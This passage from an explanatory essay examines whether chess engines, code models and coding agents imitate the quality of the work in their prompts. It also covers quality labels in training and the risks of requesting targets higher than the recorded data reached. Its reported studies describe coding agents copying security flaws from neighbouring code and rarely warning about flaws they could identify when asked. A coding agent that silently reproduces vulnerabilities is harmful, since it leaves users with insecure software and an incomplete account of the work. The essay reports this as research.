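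Networks that don't imitate weak players can also find the right answer internally and then not use it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at some intermediate layer, but later layers replaced that move, usually with a quieter one. Making the network give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of these solutions. Leela didn't learn from weak human players, so finding the right answer inside a network that gives a wrong one doesn't prove that imitation is the cause. In Maia-2, we can attribute the wrong answer to the stated rating because nothing else changed.

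### From chess to language

A prompt that asks for expert work resembles Maia-2's rating input, but Maia-2 was trained with an accurate rating for every position. A language model usually has to infer quality, as Karvonen's model did from the moves. Even with accurate labels in training, a model may not perform at the level requested. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) put the players' ratings at the start of each game transcript, much as a prompt might open with a statement of quality. When its rating was set to 2500 and it faced opponents of that strength, their model performed at only about 2260 unless it also searched through possible continuations.

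Another difference is that Maia-2 does all its work on a position before it produces a move, whereas a language model often works through a problem in the text it writes. If the language model imitates a novice, it writes a novice's steps, and the network may never compute an expert's intermediate results. A probe would then have nothing to find. The chess results therefore carry over best to short answers that the model can work out before it writes the first word.

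Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion for knowledge of single facts, which is the easiest case. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model, play historical figures such as Darwin, and tested it with linear probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. Prompting was enough to make the model speak in character, but it barely changed how the probes scored claims that the character would have believed and we now know to be false.

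Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character did little more. It raised the score of these claims by 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. When challenged, the fine-tuned model stood by the claims only 14% of the time. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which makes a model behave badly in general, had a larger effect, raising the score of some false claims about history by 0.28. The model playing a Victorian still kept track of facts that its character would have denied, although Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. Playing a Victorian also differs from doing a task badly.

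Probe results for language need the same caution as those for chess, because much of what a probe finds may come straight from the input. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested whether a model could tell which of three approaches would suit a person asking for advice, such as challenging them instead of offering support. A probe on the model's internal state before it replied identified the right approach 65.4% of the time, while the replies took that approach only 30.8% of the time. But a probe on the model's initial representation of the words already reached 59.9%.

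In the same experiment, fine-tuning the model to imitate human replies raised the probe's accuracy slightly, to 67.8%, but lowered the share of suitable replies to 23.4%. A version trained with reinforcement learning for quality gave suitable replies 44.9% of the time, although the probe did slightly worse on it, at 62.3%. In this case, the gap between what a probe could read and what the model did widened with training to imitate people and narrowed with training for quality.

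## Does flawed code in the prompt lead to flawed new code?

It is easy to check whether a model matches the quality of the text before it when that text is code, because tests can show whether a new function works. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, checked this in Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on 159 GB of public Python code from GitHub. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. The Codex models in the experiment were not trained with reinforcement learning, so they were close to pure imitators.

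Chen and colleagues thought Codex was better described as "trying" to continue its prompt than as trying to help the user. So they predicted that it would follow confused or insecure code with more of the same, even if it could write better code.

Chen and colleagues tested this with HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Each exercise describes what a function should do and has tests that the function must pass. For 30 of the exercises, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug. They then gave Codex 158 exercises, either without examples or after three other exercises whose solutions were all correct or all subtly wrong. Some prompts with examples also included a comment telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

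Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. The comment helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. The worse results after buggy examples fit the earlier calculation, in which flawed work in the prompt lowered the success rate.

The effect on the probabilities of single tokens was probably not small. Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which strongly favors the most probable tokens. At that setting, a wrong token with a probability of 30%, against 70% for the right one, would come up only about 1.4% of the time. A slight rise in the probability of a bug would therefore have been hard to see.

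### Was the model just confused?

Chen and colleagues considered a less interesting explanation, that the buggy prompts might have been strange enough to leave Codex unable to write good code. Models often do badly on input unlike their training data. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common bugs. These included off-by-one errors and single-character typos, in code that usually runs but gives a wrong answer.

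This reply is convincing for the individual bugs but less so for the whole prompt. Three documented functions in a row, each with a subtle mistake, must be much rarer on GitHub than one such function. The comment is even more unusual, since programmers seldom write instructions to ignore the bugs above. Like Karpathy's example of an IQ of 400, the instruction is so rare that a model's weak response to it is poor evidence of how models respond to more ordinary statements about quality.

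### Unwanted imitation and model size

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) later called this kind of failure "unwanted imitation" of flaws in the training data. They ran a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and sorted the 11 winning tasks by likely cause, one of which was unwanted imitation. They expected this imitation to grow with model size because larger models are better at predicting patterns of every kind. They applied the same explanation to Codex, since buggy code in the training data is likely to be followed by more buggy code.

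They also pointed out that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. The gap between scores after correct and buggy examples grew with model size. This could mean that larger models are more sensitive to the quality of the code in the prompt, but the gap could also grow if all the models were equally sensitive. If bugs cut every model's score by a quarter, a model that solves 8% of the exercises would lose 2 points and one that solves 40% would lose 10.

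McKenzie and colleagues attributed only one of the contest's winning tasks to unwanted imitation. The task was to judge whether a conclusion followed from two statements, in a form of argument that people often get wrong. Small models were right nearly every time and larger ones almost never, but the correct answer was always "Yes", so a bias towards one word could have produced either score. GPT-4 later answered nearly every question correctly. McKenzie and colleagues said the future trend for unwanted imitation was hard to predict.

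### Copying a pattern or inferring a quality level

Flawed code in the prompt could affect new code in two ways. A model might copy a pattern, for example by leaving out a safety check because a similar function nearby leaves it out. Or it might infer from the flaws that the code is low quality and write worse code in general. Copying should spread a flaw only to places where the same pattern fits, while inferring low quality should also produce other kinds of flaws. In the Codex experiment, the buggy examples solved different exercises from the one being tested, so there was little to copy directly, though a pattern such as an off-by-one error could still carry over.

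Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues ran an early test that bears on this in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They asked Copilot to write a function that removes an email address from a database. Careless code for this job allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands where the program expects ordinary text. They then made one change to the prompt at a time and counted the vulnerable suggestions:

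| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| No change | 6 of 25 |
| Names a well-known programmer as the author | 4 of 25 |
| Names Pearce as the author | 11 of 24 |
| Asks for the task "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| Notes that someone has fixed an SQL injection flaw | 12 of 25 |
| Misspells words throughout the file | 13 of 23 |
| Keeps the database password out of the code, as experts advise | 8 of 25 |
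| Adds a secure database function | 0 of 18 |
| Adds a vulnerable database function | 17 of 18 |

The neighboring function mattered by far the most. None of the suggestions had the flaw when the prompt included the secure function, and all but one had it when the prompt included the vulnerable one. Both functions ran database commands, so Copilot could simply have reused their method.

The other rows test whether the model makes a more general inference about quality, and they give little evidence that it does. Misspellings suggest a careless author without providing any insecure code to copy, and vulnerable suggestions were more common with them. But harmless edits, such as rewording a comment or replacing spaces with tabs, also gave 9 or 10 vulnerable suggestions out of 25, so the original prompt may have had unusually few. The famous name is the closest of these edits to an expert persona,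 but the difference between 4 and 6 vulnerable suggestions is too small to mean much. Asking for secure code did not help.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, studied copying from code that programmers have disabled by turning it into a comment. They took 1,000 Python files with known defects, cut out the defective code and put it back nearby as a comment. They then had Copilot and Cursor, an AI code editor, fill the gap using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the comment, the tools recreated the original defect in 394 to 589 of the files. Adding the comment increased these counts by 21% to 25% on average, depending on the tool and model, and by 58% when the comment was in the worst position. Clean commented-out code of the same length had less effect.

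When Huang and colleagues deleted the second half of each defective comment, the increase was still 10% to 32% on average, so the tools could complete a flawed pattern from its beginning, not just copy it word for word. Marking the comment "Vulnerable" barely helped, and the instruction "Do not refer to the commented-out code" reduced defects by at most 22%. But the commented-out code had originally stood in the gap, so it was a strong clue to what belonged there. A tool could follow it without inferring anything about the programmer's skill.

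Copying and inference are harder to tell apart when the model has to continue the flawed code itself. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reversed one operator in the first part of a HumanEval solution, for instance by changing a plus to a minus. One model, CodeGen-2B-Mono, completed 54.9% of the programs correctly from the original beginnings but only 3.1% from the altered ones. When the researchers removed the unfinished code, the model completed 9.3% correctly.

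The last figure shows that the model did worse with the flawed beginning than with none. The model may not have lowered its standards, because even a perfect programmer would struggle to finish some of these programs without changing the line that was already wrong. Replacing the suspect line before completing the program raised the score to 24.9%. The Codex experiment avoids this problem, since its buggy functions were complete and the new function didn't depend on them.

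An example in *Coding in a Bubble?* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that how plausible a flaw looks can matter more than how bad it is. The researchers asked models to adapt code that added two status values, in a program that needed a bitwise OR instead. GPT-4o kept the plus sign, giving it a probability of 100%. It chose the right operation when they replaced the plus with a blank, and also when they replaced it with a minus, which is more obviously wrong. If GPT-4o had mainly been judging the competence of the code's author, the minus should have done at least as much damage as the plus. This is a single example, but on a benchmark of 3,683 such mismatches, the best of four models fixed only 52%, and the models often repeated the ones they missed.

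### Coding agents in 2026

Most of these experiments used tools that complete code in one step. Current coding agents explore a whole project, run programs and revise their work, and their developers train them to succeed at such tasks. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these agents still pick up flaws from existing code. The experiment kept each task the same and changed only the security of other code in the project.

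Their first set had 96 tasks, made from 24 web applications in four programming frameworks. An agent had to build the server side of a new application from a written specification. The project was either otherwise empty or already contained up to five finished applications, in secure or insecure versions. The finished applications all worked correctly, and the new one didn't depend on them. An attempt succeeded if the new application passed tests of its functions and withstood a set of attacks.

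Sun and colleagues ran GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on every task three times. With insecure neighbors, the success rate was on average 3.4 percentage points lower than with no neighbors, with drops ranging from 2.1 points for Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbors raised it by 4.4 points on average, so the gap between secure and insecure projects was 7.8 points. A drop of 3.4 points is about 10 of the 288 attempts that each agent made, and on its own it could be partly luck. However, the rate fell for all three agents, and when the researchers told them to follow the existing style, five neighbors had a larger effect than one.

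The second set used real projects written in C and C++, languages in which a missing check can let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. Sun and colleagues took 20 places that had once contained such a flaw, removed the code and asked agents to write it again from a short description. They made two versions of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere was secure and one in which it was insecure. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old flaw no longer crashed it. They added two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and ran each task five times.

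Here the success rate was 35.4 points lower on average in the insecure version than in the secure one. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points, and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 91% to 42%. These tasks have no version without existing code, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from insecure code lowering the success rate and how much from secure code raising it.

In one task, an agent had to write code for a smart-card program that adds two bytes to the end of a file path. A related file contained nearly the same code, which in the secure version of the project first checked that the path had room for the bytes. GPT-5.6 Sol found this file in both versions and reused its code. It included the check in the secure version but left it out in the insecure one, where the resulting program crashed.

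Sun and colleagues selected tasks where the project already contained similar code for agents to follow, so the 35-point gap applies to tasks of that kind. They considered 804 flaws whose fix changed a single function, and an automatic search found similar code elsewhere in the project for 253 of them. Agents also had more reason to read the surrounding code than in the web tasks, which they could finish even if they ignored it.

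### Instructions about style and care

Sun and colleagues then added a sentence or two to the prompt, telling agents to follow the project's structure and style. The gap in the C and C++ tasks widened for every agent, to between 39 and 55 points. In the web tasks, GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighboring code doubled to 9 points.

Another instruction told agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in its bugs. This narrowed the gap for all five agents in the C and C++ tasks. In the web tasks, it returned Opus 5 to the level it reached without neighbors but did not change GPT-5.6 Sol's loss. It also made secure neighbors less helpful than they were under the style instruction. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, rather than only on the flawed code.

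The third addition was a general request to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities. It considerably improved web applications written without neighbors, unlike the request for secure code that Pearce and colleagues tried on Copilot. In the C and C++ tasks, it raised success in both versions of the project, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% in the secure version and 68% in the insecure one. With either the warning or the security request, gaps of 11 to 32 points between the two versions remained across the five agents.

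This makes the security request useful, but the request both asks for a high standard and tells the agent which property of the code matters. The original task descriptions didn't mention the flaws being tested, so the request doesn't test the effect of a quality statement alone.

### Did the agents know better?

Sun and colleagues later asked GLM 5.3, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra whether vulnerable code they had written in the insecure C and C++ projects contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked in a separate copy of the conversation why they had written the code this way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed other code with a similar flaw.

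The first answer shows that the agents could often find the flaw when asked, but not that they had noticed it while writing, since a question about bugs gave them a reason to look. In the chess experiments, by contrast, probes found information in the network as it chose its move. The agents rarely raised the problem unprompted. Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in 11.8% of its final messages on vulnerable code and Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

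The second answer could be an explanation made up afterwards, but the comparison between projects is independent evidence that existing code affected what the agents wrote. GLM 5.3 mentioned recalling the original code in 64% of its reasoning records, but memory can't explain the gap because the missing code was the same in both versions. Memory is a greater concern in studies without such a comparison. For example, *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) describes GPT-3.5 recreating a project's original bug, which it might have learned in training.

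### Copying, carelessness or consistency

Sun and colleagues also tested whether agents infer a general lack of care from flawed code. They gave agents web tasks in projects where the existing applications had flaws that could not occur in the new application. For example, the existing applications might be full of SQL injection flaws when the new one has no database. An agent that took these flaws as a sign of low standards should have become careless about other things. The effects were small and inconsistent, even though the prompt told agents to follow the existing style, an instruction that had made relevant flaws more harmful.

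In a further test, the neighboring code had only one kind of security flaw. The flaws that increased most clearly in the new code were poorly protected passwords, access to forbidden files and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page. Each became more common when the neighboring code had the same flaw, while other kinds of flaw had little effect. This favors copying over an inferred quality level as the main explanation for these agents' behavior.

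This result doesn't rule out a small effect of inferred quality. The neighboring applications passed all their functional tests, so apart from security they looked like competent work, and even relevant flaws had lowered success by only a few points in the web tasks. A project with misleading names, broken tests and careless comments would be stronger evidence of low standards. The result may also not apply to base models. Codex did worse after bugs in unrelated functions, which copying explains less easily. Later training may have taught agents not to match the general quality of the surrounding code, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether training explains the different results.

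Agents may also follow existing code because users usually want them to. A new function that handles errors differently from the functions around it is harder to maintain, and a check may have been left out deliberately because another part of the program already does it. On this view, the agent is trying to do the job well but gives too much weight to consistency. The agents' own explanations fit this view, as does the finding that the effect was stronger when the prompt asked for the existing style.

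But an explicit request for security should override consistency with the existing code, and it did so only partly. Even with that request, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote vulnerable code or failed to produce a working build in 32% of its attempts in the insecure C and C++ projects. It had no such failures in the secure ones. The agent may not have noticed that consistency and security conflicted, since it can copy a familiar block of code without checking whether it is safe.

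## What happens when quality is labelled during training?

In ordinary training text, a phrase such as "full marks" is only loosely connected to good work, and the strength of the connection is unknown. Researchers can build a stronger connection by labelling each piece of training data with its quality, training a model to imitate the labelled data, and then putting the label they want into the prompt. Such a label gives the quality level q almost directly, whereas a quality statement in the earlier calculation was only a clue to it. If the reasoning behind Karpathy's advice is right, a high label should improve the model's work and a low label should make it worse.

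### Asking for a score in advance

An early version of this experiment used games and simulated robots. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer on recorded play of varying quality. (This team is not the one that tested Codex.) The model learned only to predict the next action in a recording, so nothing in its training favored high scores. But before each action the researchers inserted the return-to-go, which is the total reward from that point to the end of the episode:

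R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T.

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and T is the last step. Suppose that a recorded game has three moves, which earn 2, 0 and 3 points. The returns-to-go are then 5, 3 and 3, and the model trains on the sequence

5, position 1, move 1, 3, position 2, move 2, 3, position 3, move 3.

Another player starts from the same position and earns 0, 1 and 0 points, which gives returns-to-go of 1, 1 and 0. An imitator without these numbers would sometimes choose one player's first move and sometimes the other's. With the numbers, it can learn that one move follows a 5 and the other follows a 1.

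To use the trained model, an operator writes in the reward wanted, say 5, and the opening position. If the model's first move earns 2 points, the software subtracts them and writes in 3 before the second move. If the second move earns nothing, the target for the last move is still 3. Had the first move earned only 1 point, the next target would have been 4, and the model would have had to imitate players who did better from there. (Targets higher than any player reached are a separate problem.)

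In one test, a player earned a reward at a door in the last of three rooms, but only after picking up a key in the first. Chen and colleagues trained models on 10,000 episodes of random actions, which succeed about 3% of the time. Models that imitated these episodes succeeded in 1.6% of attempts without returns-to-go and 94.6% with them. The training data already contained successful episodes, and the returns-to-go labels let the model distinguish them from the failures.

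Their tests on simulated robots show when such labels help. The table gives averages over three robots, on a scale where an expert program scores 100:

| Source of the recordings | Imitation without labels | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| One program of middling skill | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| A middling program and an expert one, in equal parts | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| A program's whole history of learning, up to middling skill | 22.9 | 62.0 |

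The labels made no difference on average when all the recordings came from one middling program, but a large difference when skill varied. The mixture formula predicts this, because a label can't select better work when all the data is about equally good. The comparison is imperfect because the imitators without labels used a simpler type of network, which had done better than a transformer in the researchers' trials.

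Low targets worked too. In the video game Pong and on two of the robots, the model's scores almost exactly matched the requested scores over a wide range. However, a return-to-go reflects only what happened, which may be partly due to luck. In a game of chance, a high target would make the model imitate lucky winners, including some who played recklessly.

### Marking sentences as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the method to language models. They trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch. In one experiment, an automatic classifier estimated how offensive each sentence of the training text was, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before the sentence accordingly. To generate text, they began with the "good" marker and blocked the "bad" one. The average toxicity score of the model's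 text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes this as imitating internet text conditioned on its score. This is Karpathy's "condition on good performance" carried out during training.

The effect also persisted under prompts designed to defeat it. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that would provoke offensive text. Both models became more toxic over the ten rounds of searching, but the one trained with markers stayed up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one. A label with a consistent meaning throughout training can therefore still influence the output when the prompt contains contrary clues, although it doesn't cancel them. Introducing the markers late worked less well than using them from the start.

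These markers measured offensiveness rather than skill. In a second experiment, "good" meant that a line of Python code followed the language's official style guide. The resulting model broke the style rules less often than an ordinary model but did worse on the HumanEval programming exercises. A marker's meaning depends on the criterion used to label the training data, which in this experiment was formatting.

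### Web addresses as labels

A web address is an indirect sign of quality, because some sites are much more reliable than others. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the source website's address before each training document. They removed the addresses for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text.

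They then invented a suitable website for each test, such as a fact quiz site for one set of science questions, and put its address at the start of the prompt. The ordinary model's average rose from 55.7 to 55.8 and the specially trained model's from 56.7 to 57.2. When Gao and colleagues repeated the end of the ordinary model's training with different text, its average varied by about 0.1, so its gain could easily be chance. The specially trained model's gain is small but probably real. The sites didn't exist, so the model can't have learned anything about these addresses and must have responded to the words in them.

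Each of these prompts also contained five worked examples, which already showed the model what kind of text to write. Addresses mattered more when the prompt had no examples. On a test of common sense, the specially trained model scored 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a real trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. It scored 54.7% with no address, so the Fact Monster address raised the score more than the 4chan address lowered it. On three other tests, the gap between the two sites was 4 to 5 points. Gao and colleagues didn't include the ordinary model in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gap depends on the special training.

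Labelling documents by site made training more efficient even without the words in the addresses. When the researchers replaced every address with a random string, the model still averaged 56.7 without an address in the prompt, so identifying which documents came from the same site was apparently enough. But a user could hardly steer that model with an invented site, since a new random string contains no words to interpret.

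### Ratings from a judge model

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, labelled general quality and used much larger models. An existing language model rated each document from 1 to 5 for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency, then gave an overall rating and a critique of one or two sentences. The researchers turned the overall rating into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and put either the label or the critique before the document. They then trained their models to predict text in the usual way.

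In the main experiments, only two collections of maths and code had labels, making up about 22% of the training text. A model of 7.5 billion parameters trained this way from scratch averaged 48.7 on eight tests, compared with 43.1 for an ordinary model trained on the same documents. Most of the gain came in maths and code. The score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 35.8% to 50.2%, but the score on a set of science questions fell by 2 points.

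Cui and colleagues also further trained a 12-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 12 or 18 trillion tokens. Labels usually helped here as well. After 18 trillion tokens, for example, further training on code gave a HumanEval score 10 points higher with labels than without. Further training on maths text, however, lowered the GSM8K score from 92.1% to 78.3% without labels and to 87.5% with them, so the labels reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

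Labels helped less in fine-tuning on three sets of model answers, raising the average by 0.8 to 1.7 points. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the data, which had already been selected for quality and so left the judge less to distinguish. The robot recordings from a single middling program showed the same pattern more clearly. The gain on one of the three sets rose from 1.7 to 2.4 points when the judge compared answers in pairs instead of rating them one at a time.

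### Separating the prompt from the training

A label in the prompt might raise any model's score, even without special training. To check this, Cui and colleagues also tested the ordinary model with the same labels, using whichever worked best, or none. Training with labels might also improve a model even when the prompt contains no label, so they tested the specially trained model without one too.

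These comparisons used a 7.5-billion-parameter model that had already gone through 95 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining. After further training with labels, it averaged 46.8 with no label in the prompt, the same as the ordinary model, and 53.1 with the label "medium-high". The gain therefore needed both the training with labels and the label in the prompt.

The researchers picked the best label by looking at results on the tests themselves, which favors a model whose scores vary a lot from label to label, even if every model gets the same choice. But this choice of label can't explain most of the gain, because the three highest labels all gave averages above 51. A user who had asked for "high" without comparing labels would have got 51.7.

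### What a "low" label does

The full results for this model allow a stricter test, in which only the label changes:

| Label in the prompt | GSM8K (maths) | MATH (maths) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| Low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| Medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
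| Medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| High | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

The average for "low" is almost the same as for no label, and Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned what the labels mean. But the "low" label cut the GSM8K score by nearly 10 points and raised the MBPP score by more than 9, and these changes offset each other in the average.

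In maths, the labels had roughly the effect that the imitation argument predicts. The model solved twice as many GSM8K problems with "high" as with "low", although its parameters and the problems were the same. Changing the label does for a language model what changing the stated rating does for Maia-2. A researcher who saw only the answers given under "low" would badly underestimate the model's ability.

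The expected order of the labels did not hold for code. When the researchers trained a model on labelled code alone, "low" scored higher than "high" on both tests, with 38.5% against 36.0% on HumanEval and 58.5% against 50.3% on MBPP. The most likely reason is that the judge rated every document as educational writing, so it could mark down sound code for not teaching anything. A typical critique for a rating of 2 begins "Strong technical implementation but fundamentally misaligned with educational purpose".

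Only about 3.5% of that code collection earned the top rating, and Cui and colleagues found that this top-rated code leaned towards a narrow, templated style. The model followed the label, but the label didn't track whether code works. On MBPP, the "high" label produced programs over 60% longer than the "low" label did, and they failed more often because they relied on software libraries that the test environment didn't have.

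A label can also change a model's style in a way that looks like a change in ability. MBPP originally required the model to work out each function's name from an example. With the "high" label, the model tended to use longer, more descriptive names, and 58% of its answers used the wrong one, compared with 4% when the prompt had no label. Its score with the "high" label rose from 21.8% to 59.4% after the researchers changed the test to supply the name. The table uses this corrected version.

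In the MBPP column, every label helped, even "low", which also suggests that a label does more than indicate quality. Only the maths and code collections had labels, so any label is evidence that the text belongs to one of them. An unlabelled maths problem or program is also unlike most of the maths and code in this stage of training. Comparisons between labels are therefore better evidence about quality than comparisons between a label and no label.

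### Why not throw the bad work away?

A developer who can identify poor work could delete it, and sometimes this works as well as labelling it. In the key-and-door test, a model that imitated only the successful episodes succeeded 95.1% of the time, about as often as the Decision Transformer. But deleting data leaves less to learn from. On a small set of recordings of the video game Breakout, a model that imitated only the best tenth scored 28.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100, while the Decision Transformer used all the recordings and scored 267.5.

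Discarding low-quality data can also harm language models. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, deleting the worst documents reduced unwanted text about as well as markers did, but it harmed general ability on two of the three tasks. Cui and colleagues trained models on maths documents with only the top rating, the top two ratings or the top three, with labels in every case. Including lower ratings gave better results, and the model trained only on the top rating eventually got worse as it saw the same documents repeatedly. Poor work still contains facts and methods worth learning, and an imitator can benefit from it as long as the labels distinguish it from good work.

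### What carries over to ordinary prompts

These experiments show that a few words about quality can have a large effect on what a model writes, provided that training has tied them to quality. Nobody labelled the web so that words such as "expert" or "correct" reliably marked good text, and the code results show that even deliberate labelling can miss the quality a user cares about. Words about quality should therefore usually have less effect on an ordinary model.

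Such prompts may still affect the ordinary model's output. Gao and colleagues found that starting with Wikipedia's address made even this model's text less toxic, presumably because ordinary training text already connects that address with a certain kind of writing. The result most relevant to Karpathy's advice comes from Cui and colleagues' tests of critiques, which offered the ordinary model 50 plain-English descriptions, including "Excellent, expert-level content" and "Flawless accuracy and deep expertise". With the best of these, it averaged 49.6, compared with 46.8 when the options were the five labels or no label. Its score on MATH rose from 39.6% to 48.7%, but its GSM8K score stayed the same and its MBPP score fell.

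This gain of nearly 3 points probably overstates what a user could expect. The researchers chose the winning sentence from 50 candidates by its results on the same tests, and some candidates described poor work, so the winner may not have been praise. Many of the candidates also call the text a technical document, which could help by indicating its type rather than its quality. A model trained with critiques reached 55.7, so deliberately pairing such sentences with documents during training added another 6 points to what wording alone achieved.

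Some developers label some of their training text. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google trained PaLM 2 with toxicity markers on a fraction of the pretraining text. A user who doesn't know the markers can't take full advantage of them, because a plain request for good work is not the label the model learned.

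## Can a prompt ask for better work than the training data contains?

However strongly a prompt asks for quality, it can only select the best kind of work the model has learned to imitate, but users can still ask for more than that. Karpathy warned against requesting an IQ of 400 and suggested in the talk that there is a right amount to request, with worse results if the number is higher or lower.

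### Authors who never wrote anything

Asking a language model to answer as someone with an IQ of 400 steers it toward texts that mention such an IQ, and many of those are probably science fiction or jokes. No one with that IQ has written anything the model could imitate. IQ scores have an average of 100 and, on most tests, a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 400 would be 20 standard deviations above the average. If scores followed a normal distribution that far out, fewer than one person in 10^88 would reach it.

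Fiction about geniuses is a poor source of brilliant work, because a novelist can describe a brilliant mind without having one. The narrator can report that the heroine glanced at the equations and saw the proof, then move on to the next scene. An ideal imitator that recognizes the genre will do the same. If the heroine explains her reasoning, the explanation can be no better than the novelist could make it.

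A disappointing answer to this request is weak evidence of the model's limits, because it reflects the ability of the character the model is imitating. Without a prompt, a base model would produce conversations about as clever, on average, as those in its training data. If a prompt opened with two mathematicians working on a problem, the same model would produce cleverer ones. Any one text therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

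### Scores that no recording reached

The Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded play to match a requested score, allows a cleaner test. Its request is a number, with no associations from fiction, and an operator can easily set it higher than any score in the recordings. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators generally start with a target above the highest theoretically possible score to push the model towards higher rewards, but that a target far too high or too low usually makes the results worse. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) also describes very large targets as standard practice in tests.

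Setting a target slightly above the recorded range makes some sense. The network multiplies the target by learned weights, so such a target will probably have much the same effect as the highest number within the range. An operator who doesn't know the best recorded score can therefore get the best available behavior by aiming a little too high. Training doesn't determine how the network responds to targets far outside the range.

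Some models barely respond to the target, so asking them for more does no harm but achieves almost nothing. Yang and Zhang varied the target across the range of returns in a standard benchmark, ran each model 30 times per target and compared the scores requested with the scores achieved. One Decision Transformer had learned from middling recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. On a scale where an expert program scores about 100, its root-mean-square error was 29 points. This kind of model scores about 43 in ordinary tests, and a model that always scored 43 would miss by about 30 points if the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100.

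Even an achievable target can fail if no single recording reached it. Suppose one player earns 5 points in the first half of a game and none in the second, and another earns none in the first half and 5 in the second. Both pass through the same position at half-time. Copying the first player before half-time and the second afterwards would earn 10 points. But both recordings begin with a return-to-go of 5, so the training data never pairs a return-to-go of 10 with the first player's opening moves. Wang and colleagues describe this difficulty in combining parts of different recordings as inherent in this type of model.

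Yang and Zhang trained a second network to estimate the average future reward of each action, and penalized the model whenever a higher target led it to an action with a lower estimate. With this penalty and a small change to the network's design, the average miss on HalfCheetah fell to 12 points, and the score in ordinary tests was 65. The requested number now had a meaning beyond the recordings, but the model had learned it from information about reward as well as by imitation.

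### When the best result was luck

High targets can also go wrong even when the training data contains returns that high. Murphy (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that asking for a high return "can fail dramatically" when chance affects the outcome, because the request also selects runs that succeeded by luck.

For example, suppose that players choose between two bets. The safe bet always pays 6. The wild bet pays 10 one time in five and otherwise pays nothing, so its average is 2. Half of the recorded players chose each bet, and an ideal imitator learns from their records:

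| Payoff requested | Bet the imitator chooses | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each bet half the time | 4 |
| 6 | Safe | 6 |
| 10 | Wild | 2 |

Only the wild bet ever paid 10, so an imitator asked for 10 always chooses it, and the user does worse than if they had requested nothing. More recordings wouldn't help, because the imitator has correctly inferred what people who won 10 had done. The problem is that the labels record what each player happened to win. If they gave each bet's average payoff instead, the highest label would be 6, and the imitator would choose the safe bet when asked for it.

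A prompt for "the stock picks that made their author a fortune" has the same flaw, since the largest gains in a year often come from reckless bets of a kind that ruined other people. Luck should matter less for a proof or a program, because its correctness doesn't depend on later events. But faulty reasoning sometimes leads to a correct final answer, so it is safer to ask for correct reasoning as well.

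### How an imitator can beat its sources
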